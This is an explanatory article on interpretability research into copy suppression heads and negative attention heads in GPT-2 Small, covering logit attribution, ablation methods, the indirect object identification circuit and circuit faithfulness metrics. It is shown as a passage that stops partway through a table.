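# Copy suppression heads and suppression neurons in the final layers of transformers

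## How model components raise and lower token scores

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or part of one) a score for how likely it is to come next. On the text "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers of GPT-2 Small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, raise the score of "love". Repeating a recent word is often a good guess, but not here. An attention head in one of the last layers lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely. Without that head, the model completes the phrase as "love and love".

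McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) named copy suppression in *Copy Suppression*, and their example is L10H7, head 7 of layer 10 in GPT-2 Small. Copy suppression has three steps: earlier components predict a token that already appears in the text, the head attends back to where it appears, and the head writes a vector that lowers that token's score. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads, both numbered from zero, so only one layer follows L10H7. McDougall and colleagues call any attention head that mainly lowers the model's confidence in particular tokens a negative head. Single neurons can have a related effect. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes one that lowers the scores of all whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which in ordinary text are years.

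Components that lower a token's score are easy to miss because some methods for tracing an answer through a model identify only the components that raise the answer's score. They are also easy to misinterpret, mostly for arithmetic reasons.

### From a running sum to a score

At each token position the model carries a vector, 768 numbers long in GPT-2 Small. It begins as the embedding of the token at that position, together with a code for the position itself. Each layer consists of an attention part and then an MLP part (a multi-layer perceptron, a bank of neurons). Each part reads the vector, computes something and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. The heads in a layer work in parallel, so the layer's attention output splits cleanly into one vector per head.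 At the end of the model the stream at a given position is a plain sum:

z = embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

Even the first term, the token embedding, can help predict the next token. For example, the embedding of "Barack" can favour "Obama" when sent straight to the output with no layers in between.

Layers only add to the residual stream, so no component can overwrite what another has written. What layer 3 writes is still there at layer 11 unless a component in between adds its opposite. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of heads and neurons that do this, and compared it to memory management. A late component lowers the score of "love" in the same way, by adding a vector that points away from "love".

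Two operations turn z into scores. The final normalisation divides z by a scale σ, which is the root mean square of its entries after subtracting their mean. The unembedding matrix W_U then supplies one vector for each vocabulary token t, written W_U[t] and called the token's unembedding direction. The token's score, or logit, is a dot product:

logit(t) = (z / σ) · W_U[t]

The layer normalisation in GPT-2 does a little more than this. It subtracts the mean of the entries and applies learned gains and offsets. As Elhage and colleagues point out, all of these are fixed operations that one can multiply into the neighbouring weights in advance, which leaves only the division by σ. McDougall and colleagues ran their experiments on weights prepared in that way. (The offsets leave behind a constant for each token, identical on every text, which the formulas here omit.)

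Because z is a sum, the logit is a sum as well, with one term for each component. A component whose output is o adds

direct effect of o on t = (o / σ) · W_U[t]

A component's output raises token t's logit if its dot product with W_U[t] is positive, lowers it if negative, and leaves it unchanged if zero. Each output vector has about 50,000 of these dot products, one for each token in the vocabulary. That many directions cannot all be perpendicular to one another in 768 dimensions, so an output that changes one token's logit will always change others to some degree.

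The formula contains one approximation. σ depends on all of z, so removing o would also change σ and rescale every other component's contribution, but researchers usually hold σ at its value from the unaltered run. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) derives the dot product from the causal definition of a direct effect under this condition. For many purposes the scale hardly matters. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) omits it from its dot products, after attempts to approximate it gave similar correlations. But the formula misses almost all the influence of a few neurons that act mainly by changing σ.

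### Negative relative to what

Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

p(t) = exp(logit(t)) / Σ exp(logit(j)), summing over all tokens j

A component that adds the same constant c to every logit multiplies each exponential and their sum by exp(c), so every probability stays the same. If a head adds −2 to the logit of *love*, the effect on the probability of *love* therefore depends on what the head adds to the other tokens' logits.

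Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, and a late head lowered one of them. The numbers are invented.

| Token | Logit before | Head adds | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | 3 | −2 | 1 | 0.705 | 0.245 |
| war | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.259 | 0.665 |
| peace | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.035 | 0.090 |

The head adds nothing to the logit for "war", but the probability of "war" more than doubles. Suppose a different head adds 1 to the logit for "love", 3 to "war" and 3 to "peace". The logits are then 4, 5 and 3, each 3 higher than in the table, so the probabilities are identical. This head suppresses "love" just as strongly as the first, even though it raises the logit for "love".

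One remedy is to centre the contributions by subtracting their average over the whole vocabulary, as McGrath and colleagues do. Both heads then contribute −1.33 to "love" and +0.67 to each of the other two. Centring works less well with a real vocabulary, because the average includes tens of thousands of tokens that have no chance of coming next. A component that adds 1 to "love", 3 to "war" and nothing to any other token still has a centred contribution of about +1 for "love", even though it moves probability from "love" to "war" when those are the only two candidates. To compare two candidates, it is safer to subtract one logit from the other, because the difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities and any constant added to both cancels out.

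### What a head writes and what a neuron writes

An attention head moves information between positions. At a destination position i it assigns each position j up to and including i an attention weight A(i, j). The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The head then passes each source vector x(j) through a fixed matrix W_OV and adds up the results in proportion to the weights:

o(i) = Σ A(i, j) · W_OV x(j), summing over source positions j

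A second fixed matrix, W_QK, produces the attention weights by comparing the vector at i with the vector at each j. Elhage and colleagues treat the two matrices as separate circuits. The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it writes as a result. With the attention weights held fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the source vectors, so its direct effect on a token's score also splits into one contribution per source position.

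In the running example, the destination is "and", the last token of the text. The residual stream there already contains the prediction of "love", which causes the QK circuit of L10H7 to attend heavily to the earlier "love". The OV circuit turns the vector at that earlier position into an output with a negative dot product with W_U["love"], which lowers the score of "love". The behavior of both circuits can be seen in the head's weights.

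Attention weights cannot be negative, so when a head lowers a token's score, the minus sign must come from its OV circuit. An attention map, the usual picture of what a head does, therefore cannot distinguish a head that copies "love" from one that suppresses it, because both attend to that word. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini), a recent paper on long texts, makes a related argument that detectors which reward a head for attending to the same token the model then generates capture where the head reads but miss what it writes.

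An MLP neuron is simpler. It has an input vector w_in, a bias b and an output vector w_out. From the normalised stream x at its own position it computes an activation a = g(w_in · x + b), and it adds a · w_out to the stream. In GPT-2 the function g is the GeLU, a smooth curve that follows its input when that is large and positive, flattens to zero when it is large and negative, and never drops below about −0.17 in between. The neuron's direct effect on token t is

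a · (w_out · W_U[t]) / σ

The activation is almost always either positive or close to zero, so when the neuron fires strongly, the sign of w_out · W_U[t] determines whether it raises or lowers the logit of token t. This dot product depends only on the weights, so one can list the tokens a neuron lowers without running the model on any text. For a neuron in the last layer, the list covers its whole effect on the logits, apart from its influence on σ, because no later component uses its output.

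Suppression heads and neurons behave differently largely because they are built differently. A head's output depends on the token it attends to, so a single head can suppress "love" in one sentence and "Beijing" in the next. A neuron can only add more or less of one fixed vector, so it lowers the same set of tokens every time it fires.

### Reading the middle of the model, and taking parts out

The claim that earlier layers "favour" a token is based on the logit lens. This technique applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as though the model ended there, and ranks tokens by the resulting scores. In "All's fair in love and", "love" ranks high at the position of "and" before L10H7 acts.

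The logit lens gives sensible readings on GPT-2, but *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it fails to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The paper adds that even where the lens seems to work, its output is hard to interpret because layers may represent the same feature differently. It proposes the tuned lens, which uses a learned conversion from intermediate states to predictions. The plain logit lens is adequate for L10H7, but anyone applying the method to another model family should check the lens before trusting what it shows about a head.

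A component's direct effect is limited to the path from its output straight to the logits. L10H7 also affects the logits indirectly, because the layer 10 MLP, the twelve heads of layer 11 and the last MLP all read the residual stream after L10H7 has written to it. McGrath and colleagues take their definitions of direct and total effects from causal inference. Measuring the direct effect means replacing the component's output while keeping every other component at its value from the unaltered run. For the total effect, everything downstream recomputes after the same replacement. A head in an early layer can have almost no direct effect and still be indispensable, because its contribution passes through other components. A component can also have a large direct effect but a small total effect, when later components make up for its loss. If a head's direct effect on "love" is −2, removing its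 direct contribution raises the logit of "love" by 2.

Removing a component, or ablating it, means putting some other vector in place of its output, and the choice of vector affects the result.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value, because later parts of the model may rely on the component's average output as a constant offset. They also found that zero ablation gave noisy results. They preferred mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a set of reference texts. This removes only the information that varies across those texts. For example, if a head always outputs some name, its mean output still indicates that a name belongs here, but not which name. Mean-ablating the same head with different reference texts is therefore a different intervention each time.

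Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on one other prompt. The replacement is a vector the model actually produces, but any single replacement also carries incidental features of the prompt it came from. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts for each ablation and found that the direct effect of the ablated layer fell to about zero on average, with a large spread between replacements.

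Two measures then express how far an ablation changed the output. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next; lower is better, and training minimises its average. The KL divergence compares the full distribution P of the intact model with the distribution Q after ablation:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · ln(P(t) / Q(t)), summing over all tokens t

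KL divergence is zero when the intact and ablated models' output distributions are identical and positive otherwise, whether the ablation helped or hurt. In the three-token example, ablating the head gives a KL divergence of 0.45 whatever the next word is, but the effect on loss depends on that word. If it is "war", the head reduces the loss from 1.35 to 0.41, and if it is "love", the head raises it from 0.35 to 1.41. As McDougall and colleagues put it, loss tracks whether a component is useful, while KL divergence tracks how much it affects the output. The two measures can also differ for rare tokens. When the correct token has a tiny probability, a head can shift its logit enough to change the loss noticeably while the KL divergence stays close to zero.

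### The Mary and John task

Much of the evidence on negative heads comes from one artificial task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model has to predict the next word of a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object (IO). The wrong name, "John", is the subject (S) and occurs twice. Discarding the repeated name and outputting the remaining one solves every case.

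Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filled at random with single-token names, places and objects. For mean ablation, they built a parallel set with the same grammar but three unrelated names. No name in these sentences was the obvious answer, so a head's average output over the set did not indicate one.

Their main measure is the logit difference, the logit of the IO name minus the logit of the S name. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 Small averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for "Mary" over "John", and it ranked the IO name above the S name 99.3% of the time. But the average probability of the IO name was only 49%, with the rest going to the other name and to other words that can follow "gave a drink to", such as "the" or "his". This may be why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same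 model. If it counts an answer as correct only when the right name scores higher than every other token, the model can rank the two names correctly and still fail.

The logit difference suits the study of single components because it is linear in the logits and any constant added to all of them cancels. A component with output o contributes

(o / σ) · (W_U[IO] − W_U[S])

and these contributions add up to the model's total, apart from the constant offsets. A head that lowers both names equally contributes nothing to this measure. A head that lowers "Mary" by 2 gets the same −2 as a head that raises "John" by 2, and it takes the two separate dot products to tell them apart.

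## Reading a negative contribution in a circuit

Many plots show how a metric such as the logit difference changes when researchers remove a head, so a head with a negative contribution has a bar that points up. If the logit difference rises by 2 when they replace the head's output, the head was contributing −2.

The next check is whether the −2 is a raw logit, a centred one or a difference between two tokens. A difference has to be split into its two parts, because quite different heads can share the same total. With invented numbers:

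| What the head does | Adds to "Mary" (answer) | Adds to "John" (repeated name) | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the answer | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Copies the repeated name | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| Lowers both names, the answer more | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| Lowers the repeated name | 0 | −2 | +2 |

The known negative heads in GPT-2 Small attend to the correct name and lower its logit, which hurts the score. A head that lowers the logit of the wrong name, "John", suppresses a token just as strongly but helps the score. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) identifies suppression heads that also help the score in two models with 160 million parameters. Searching for suppression by listing the components with negative task scores misses such heads and includes heads that copy the wrong name.

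An average over prompts can also hide a change of sign. A head that contributes −4 on three quarters of the sentences and +4 on the rest averages −2. This could happen if the head lowers the logit of "John" wherever the word occurs. It would then lower the score when John is the indirect object and raise it when John is the subject, so swapping the names would reveal the change of sign. *Copying Before Suppression* applies this kind of check, counting a candidate head as a suppressor only if it lowers the repeated name's logit and its contribution keeps the same sign both on a separate set of prompts and when the names are swapped in either direction.

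### The negative name movers

Wang and colleagues came across the negative heads while looking for the heads that produce the answer "Mary". They used a method they call path patching. They ran the model on an IOI sentence and again on the same sentence with three unrelated names. Then they repeated the original run with one head's output taken from the other sentence, holding every other head at its original output. The change could reach the logits directly or through later MLPs, but not through another head. (This is a little broader than the direct effect defined earlier, which excludes the MLPs as well.)

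Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect on the logit difference. Replacing the output of L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 greatly reduced it, and Wang and colleagues called these heads name movers. Replacing the output of L10H7 or L11H10 greatly increased it, so they called these two heads negative name movers.

"Interpretability in the Wild" tested what the heads write by simulating a head that attends entirely to one name. It took the residual stream at the name after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix and converted the result to logits. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the name was among the top five tokens. It was above 95% for all three name movers and below 20% for an average head. For the negative heads, the paper reversed the sign of the OV matrix first, and the score was 98%, against 12% for an average head. The name a negative head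 reads is therefore nearly always among the five tokens it lowers most.

A head can lower the right answer on IOI without being defective. The answer to an IOI sentence is always a word that has already appeared, so a head that discounts words the model is about to repeat will lower the right answer on every sentence in the set. The same operation helps on "All's fair in love and". Wang and colleagues could only speculate that such a head helps the model hedge against confident mistakes. McDougall and colleagues note that the negative heads do not lower the correct name enough to change the model's top prediction on IOI.

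### The same behavior on random tokens

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by another group, had reported something similar in larger models. The paper studies induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If a text contains A B and later A again, an induction head attends from the second A to B and raises the logit of B. The paper scores heads separately on whether they attend to the right token and whether they copy it. In its models with more than 16 layers (2.7 billion and 13 billion parameters), a few heads scored well on attention but had a negative copying score. The paper calls them "anti-copying prefix-search" heads and lists them among its unexplained curiosities. McDougall and colleagues shorten the name to anti-induction heads.

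The two discoveries overlap in GPT-2 Small. Wang and colleagues also ran the model on sequences of 100 random tokens, each followed by an exact repeat. In the second half, the correct next token is always the one that followed the current token in the first half, and the negative name movers contributed negatively to it.

McDougall and colleagues then measured how much each head, in models of different architectures, suppressed the correct token on repeated random sequences and the copied name on IOI. The two scores were strongly correlated among heads for which both were positive, and L10H7 ranked highest in GPT-2 Small on both. Random sequences have no grammar, so L10H7 cannot be using a rule about indirect objects there. The name "negative name mover" describes the task in which researchers found the head, but its actual role is more general.

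The correlation is limited evidence. It covers only heads that were positive on both measures, so it does not show that every anti-induction head also suppresses names. The two tests are also similar, since in both the correct answer is a token that other heads are already copying from the text. Someone who finds a negative head in a new circuit can still easily use the method, because repeated random tokens take minutes to generate and contain nothing specific to the original task.

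### When the copied word is false

On IOI and on repeated sequences, the heads lower the right answer. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, studied prompts where the heads lower an incorrect answer, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can repeat "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple" from training. On 10,000 such prompts, GPT-2 Small favoured the false word 96% of the time.

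For each head, Ortu and colleagues measured its contribution to the logit of the false word minus its contribution to the logit of the true one. A negative value favours the true word. L10H7 and L11H10 accounted for 33% and 37% of all negative contributions in the network. This difference alone doesn't show that the two heads recall facts, because a head that only lowers the false word's logit would also have a negative value.

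The separate logits for the two words show that heads L10H7 and L11H10 favour "Apple", the true word, only by lowering the logit for "Google", the false word in the prompt. Both heads attend mainly to "Google". Their average contributions to the false word's logit were −1.13 for L10H7 and −1.05 for L11H10, the lowest of any heads in the model, while their contributions to the true word's logit were below the average for their layers.

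Two interventions support this reading. Ablating both heads cut the share of prompts that the model completed with the fact from 4.13% to 0.65%. Ortu and colleagues strengthened the heads by multiplying each head's attention weight from the last token to the false word by five. They did this after softmax, so the other weights stayed the same, and the share of factual completions rose from 4% to 50%. Changing three heads in Pythia 6.9B, a larger model of a different design, raised it from 30% to 50%. They chose the multiplier that worked best out of 2, 5, 10 and 100, so these figures show how much the heads can be made to influence the output. The ablation is better evidence of how much they contribute in normal use.

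Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiments and confirmed the role of these heads in both models. They also found a fault in the data. The prompts were supposed to be ones that the model completes correctly when the false statement is absent, but this held for only 5,179 of the 10,000 GPT-2 prompts. On a corrected set of 6,098, strengthening the two heads raised the number of factual completions from 304 to 2,722. (Their results table labels this condition "ablated", although the intervention makes the heads stronger.)

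Their most informative variation replaces the repeated sentence with a question: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:". The counts below are for GPT-2 Small on 4,329 such prompts. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two.

| Condition | True word | False word | Some other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
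| Both heads strengthened | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

The model almost stops giving the false word, but in most of those cases it doesn't give the true word either. If the heads were retrieving the fact, they should have corrected far more of these answers. Heads that only lower the false word's score would instead leave the model to give whichever word the rest of it ranks next.

The gain also depends heavily on subject matter. With the original sentence format, strengthening the heads put the true word ahead only in prompts about vehicles, computers and the internet. In the vehicle and computer prompts, which make up over half the data, product names usually begin with the company's name, as in "Honda Aviator", so the prompt already contains the true answer. Such prompts probably account for much of the 50% figure. In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found no comparably specialised heads.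 Their interventions raised factual completions only from 15% to 22%, and they could not tell whether more heads share the function or the logit lens fails to identify the right ones.

### Circuits that score above 100%

A circuit is a subset of a model's components that is supposed to account for some behavior. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and compare the resulting score with the whole model's.

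Suppose the positive heads for a task add 5 to the logit difference, the negative heads subtract 2, and nothing else contributes, so the model scores 3. A circuit made up of only the positive heads scores 5, which is 167% of the model's score. The circuit performs the task better than the model because it leaves out the negative heads, but as a description of the model it overstates the logit difference by two thirds.

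The IOI circuit shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Wang and colleagues included the negative heads among the 26 heads in their circuit. The circuit scored about 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. Their tables also give scores for the circuit with one or both negative heads removed.

| Circuit | Logit difference | Share of the model's 3.56 |
|---|---|---|
| All 26 heads | 3.10 | 87% |
| Without L11H10 | 3.13 | 88% |
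| Without L10H7 | 3.27 | 92% |
| Without either | 4.07 | 114% |

Removing one negative head changes the score by 0.03 or 0.17, but removing both changes it by 0.97. When one head is removed, the other apparently compensates for much of its effect, a problem that complicates ablation generally. Someone who tested the two heads in this circuit one at a time could easily dismiss both as unimportant.

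A score close to 100% doesn't guarantee that a circuit includes the negative heads, either. Wang and colleagues also built a simpler circuit without the negative heads and without the backup name movers, a group of heads that copy names mainly when the regular name movers are missing. Its score was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's differed by 0.46. In the invented example, a circuit could keep positive heads worth 3, omit positive heads worth 2 along with the negative heads, and score exactly 100% because the two omissions cancel.

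Wang and colleagues exposed the gap by knocking out the same heads in the circuit and in the whole model. If the circuit is complete, the two scores should stay close. With the simpler circuit, the scores differed clearly because the model still contained heads that the circuit lacked. The full circuit did much better when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of them. It failed a harsher test in which a search chose the heads to remove to maximize the difference between the scores, which reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score.

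These percentages also depend on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) recalculates the IOI score under different choices: removing whole heads or only the connections between them, using mean or resample ablation, and treating token positions separately or together. Each choice affects the score, and taking the mean over more reference sentences raises it. The 87% and 114% above are comparable because they come from the same procedure, but neither can safely be compared with a percentage from a paper that ablates differently.

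### Why some searches drop negative heads

Researchers increasingly find circuits by automatic search, and the quantity that the search optimises largely determines whether negative heads survive. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced a widely used algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph whose edges are the connections between components. Starting from the output and working backwards, it replaces what flows along each edge with the value from a corrupted prompt. It deletes the edge for good if

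KL(model ‖ circuit without the edge) − KL(model ‖ circuit with the edge) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

One can run the same algorithm on the task score instead, deleting an edge whenever the logit difference falls by less than τ. In the invented example, deleting the negative heads raises the score from 3 to 5. This is a fall of −2, which is below every positive threshold, so the search always deletes them. Conmy and colleagues found that no threshold recovered the negative name movers on IOI when they maximised the logit difference. KL divergence did recover them, because it grows when the output distribution moves away from the model's in either direction. However, it did so only at a low threshold, which also included many heads from outside the known circuit.

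KL divergence is less sensitive to negative heads than to positive ones when the model is very confident. With only two candidate tokens, a logit difference of 3 gives the answer a probability of 95%. Removing a head that adds 2 to the answer's logit then produces a KL divergence of 0.17, but removing a head that subtracts 2 produces only 0.05, because the probability can't rise much further. GPT-2 Small gives the correct name an average probability of 49% on IOI, and at that probability the two divergences are almost equal, at 0.43 and 0.44. A search on prompts where the model is very confident may therefore drop negative heads that it would keep on harder prompts.

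### Two scores for a circuit

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, argue that researchers had been using one word, faithfulness, for two different goals. Some want the components that help the model do the task, and others want every component that affects the task in either direction. The benchmark starts from a single ratio:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

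Here m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the full model, and ∅ the model with everything ablated. A circuit that matches the model has f = 1, and the positive heads in the invented example have f = 1.67. A search method ranks components and so yields a whole series of circuits, from tiny ones up to the full model. The benchmark computes f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and summarises the resulting curve in two ways:

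- CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve of f. Higher is better.
- CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Lower is better, and 0 is a perfect match.

CPR rewards a circuit for scoring 167%, while CMD penalises it as much as a circuit that scores 33%. Mueller and colleagues recommend using CPR to find the components that promote a behavior and CMD to explain the full algorithm behind it, including unwanted behavior. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition run on the benchmark, repeats this advice.

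The benchmark's results fit the distinction. Uniform gradient sampling, one of the methods tested, learns which edges can be cut without changing the model's output. It does nearly as well as the best method on CMD but is less competitive on CPR, as expected, since its objective doesn't reward leaving out negative components.

However, a method that finds the negative heads does not always get a better CMD score. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that a method which correctly gives negative components large importance scores, and ranks by absolute size, will include them in its circuits and be penalised for the resulting low f. In an invented example, five positive heads add 1 each, one negative head subtracts 2, and a search adds the heads one at a time. The table gives f at each circuit size, with simple averages in place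 of the areas.

| Order in which heads enter | 1 head | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average f (as in CPR) | Average distance from 1 (as in CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative head first | −0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Negative head last | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Negative head fifth | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.28 |

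The negative head has the largest effect of the six, so a ranking by absolute size puts it first, and that order scores worst on both metrics. CMD is better when the negative head is added after the positive ones have overshot, as intended, but only slightly better than when it is added last. A good CMD therefore does not show that a method has judged the negative heads correctly, and a poor one may come from ranking them too high. This matters because papers on new methods still report CMD, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) does for Llama 3.1.

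### Whether to keep the negative heads

Leaving out negative heads is reasonable when the circuit is meant to explain only how the model arrives at "Mary". The name movers and the heads that feed into them explain this, and a smaller circuit is easier to understand and test. Adding L10H7 would bring in a component that affects many other kinds of predictions and has no special connection with indirect objects.

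A circuit must include the negative heads to explain why the model gives its output and how confident it is. A circuit without them predicts a logit difference of 4.07, while the model's is 3.56. It will also mispredict the effects of editing the model. For example, weakening L10H7 and L11H10 to try to improve IOI scores would also make GPT-2 Small more likely to repeat false statements from its prompt, which a circuit of only positive heads would not show. McDougall and colleagues argue that attribution methods that find only positive components cannot faithfully explain a model's behavior.

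The choice to include or exclude negative heads from a circuit does the least harm when the paper reports the circuit's score with and without them, along with their separate contributions to the answer and the distractor. Readers can then reconstruct either version of the circuit.

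## Testing a head for copy suppression from its weights

A negative score on one task shows how a head affects that task's answer, but several kinds of head can produce the same score. A head's weights are the same for every text, so they can show what it would do with any token in the vocabulary, including tokens that appear in no test sentence. McDougall and colleagues examined L10H7's weights for this reason.

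The three steps of copy suppression (prior copying, attention and suppression) occur in ordinary prose as well as in artificial tasks. The following examples come from OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data.

| Text so far | Token that earlier layers predict and L10H7 lowers | Actual next token |
|---|---|---|
| "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess" | Adobe | passwords |
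| "tourist area in Beijing. A university in" | Beijing | Northeastern |
| "successfully stopped cocaine and" | cocaine | alcohol |

Earlier layers do the prior copying, so the head's own weights cannot confirm it. The other two steps can each be tested with a matrix that has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. The OV circuit gives a matrix of effects on the logits, and the QK circuit gives a matrix of attention scores. In a copy suppression head, the diagonal entries, where the row and column stand for the same token, should be strongly negative in the OV matrix and strongly positive in the QK matrix. L10H7 has both patterns, and an ablation that keeps only these two mechanisms preserves 76.9% of its effect.

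### A vector for each source token

Both matrices need a vector that represents "the token at this position is *love*" in the form in which L10H7 receives it. The obvious choice is the token embedding. McDougall and colleagues instead used the output of the first MLP layer, MLP0, when its only input is the token embedding. They call this the effective embedding. It depends on the token alone, because they remove the first attention layer, which could bring in information from other words. (An appendix uses the same name for the sum of this output and the original embedding, but the results are almost identical.)

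The test makes this substitution because GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding, an arrangement known as tied embeddings. The vector that represents "love" at the start of the model is therefore also the direction that raises the logit of "love" at the end. These two uses conflict. In a model with no layers in between, the logit of "Obama" after "Barack" would equal the logit of "Barack" after "Obama", because both would be the dot product of the same two vectors, even though one order is far more common. Each token would also tend to predict itself, because the dot product of a vector with itself is large.

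MLP0 can avoid the conflict by giving each token a second vector that does not also serve as a prediction. Earlier circuit studies of GPT-2 Small had found that later components often rely more on MLP0's output than on the embedding for information about which token is at a position. McDougall and colleagues checked this by subtracting the embedding from the residual stream just after MLP0 had added its output. The average loss over the first 1,024 tokens of 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, whereas it should have risen if the model still relied on the original embedding. Anyone testing a head in another model can repeat this check before using the effective embedding.

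### What the head writes

The output matrix is

W_U · W_OV · MLP0(W_E)

If e(s) is the effective embedding of source token s, the entry in row t and column s is

W_U[t] · (W_OV e(s))

Ignoring the final division by σ, column s lists what the head would add to each logit if it attended only to s and the source position contained only the identity of s. The head usually splits its attention among several positions, but an attention weight of 0.5 halves every entry in the column without changing their order. Adding a constant to the whole column would change neither the softmax output nor the order of the entries, so they can be compared by their rank within the column.

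The full matrix has about 2.5 billion entries for GPT-2 Small, but one doesn't need to store it. One can compute a column at a time by multiplying e(s) by W_OV and taking the dot product with each unembedding direction, then keep only the rank of the diagonal entry.

The table below uses invented numbers to show this matrix for three heads and a vocabulary of four tokens. The four numbers in each cell are the effects of attending to "love", "war", "peace" and "the", in that order. The diagonal is the first number in the first row, the second in the second row, and so on. A duplicate-token head attends from a word to an earlier occurrence of the same word. In the IOI circuit, such heads pass information to later heads, so the duplicate-token head in this example has no consistent effect on the logits.

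| Logit affected | Copying head | Copy suppression head | Duplicate-token head |
|---|---|---|---|
| love | 3, 0, 1, 0 | −3, 0, −1, −1 | 0, 1, 0, −1 |
| war | 0, 4, 0, 0 | 0, −4, −1, 0 | 1, 0, −1, 0 |
| peace | 1, 1, 3, 0 | −1, −1, −3, 0 | 0, −1, 1, 1 |
| the | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | −1, 0, 0, 0 |

For the copying head, the diagonal entry is the highest in every column. For the copy suppression head, it is the lowest in the columns for "love", "war" and "peace" but not "the", so this head would pass the test on 75% of this vocabulary.

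In L10H7, the diagonal entry is among the ten most negative in its column for 84.70% of the vocabulary, compared with about 0.02% expected by chance. It is in the lowest 5% of its column for 98.86% of tokens, but this criterion is much looser, since 5% of the vocabulary is about 2,500 tokens. The copy score in the IOI study had shown the same reversal for names alone.

A rank does not show the size of an effect, so a head could pass this test while changing the logits by a negligible amount. One still needs to measure its direct effect on real text. The matrix's eigenvalues provide a summary that takes less compute. They add up to the sum of the diagonal, so a negative total means that, on average, the head lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to, though it could still raise many of them.

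McDougall and colleagues then tested whether the pattern holds when the model runs on real text. In a sample of OpenWebText, they took every pair of positions where L10H7 gave the source an attention weight above 10%, and computed the direct effect of what the head moved from that source alone. The source token was among the ten most suppressed tokens in 78.24% of the pairs. Some drop from the 84.70% in the weights test is unsurprising, because a real source position also contains information about the surrounding words. The weights test also counts every vocabulary token once, while the text test counts a token each time the head attends to it.

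### Where the head attends

The attention matrix is

W_U · W_QK · MLP0(W_E)

and its entry in row p and column s is W_U[p] · (W_QK e(s)). This is the attention score, before softmax, that a source token s receives when the residual stream at the destination contains only a prediction of p. The destination is represented by an unembedding direction because copy suppression depends on which token the model is predicting there. In "All's fair in love and", the current token is "and" but the prediction is "love".

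Here the comparison is within a row, because softmax turns the scores for one destination into attention weights, and what matters is which source token scores highest for a given prediction. McDougall and colleagues scaled the query and key vectors to length √768, about 27.7, to imitate the normalisation before the head. They left out the bias terms, and doing so hardly changed the results.

For L10H7, the diagonal entry was the largest in its row for 95.72% of tokens. This test is stricter than normal use because each token competes with the whole vocabulary, rather than only with the other tokens in the text. In GPT-2 Medium, the same test identifies two of the three most negative heads on the indirect object identification (IOI) task.

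Here are invented attention scores for the same three heads. Each row is a predicted token, and each cell lists the scores of "love", "war", "peace" and "the" as source tokens.

| Predicted token | Copying head | Copy suppression head | Duplicate-token head |
|---|---|---|---|
| love | 2, 1, 3, 0 | 5, 1, 2, 0 | 1, 2, 0, 1 |
| war | 2, 1, 3, 0 | 1, 6, 2, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 2 |
| peace | 2, 1, 3, 0 | 2, 2, 5, 0 | 2, 0, 1, 1 |
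| the | 2, 1, 3, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 2 | 1, 1, 2, 0 |

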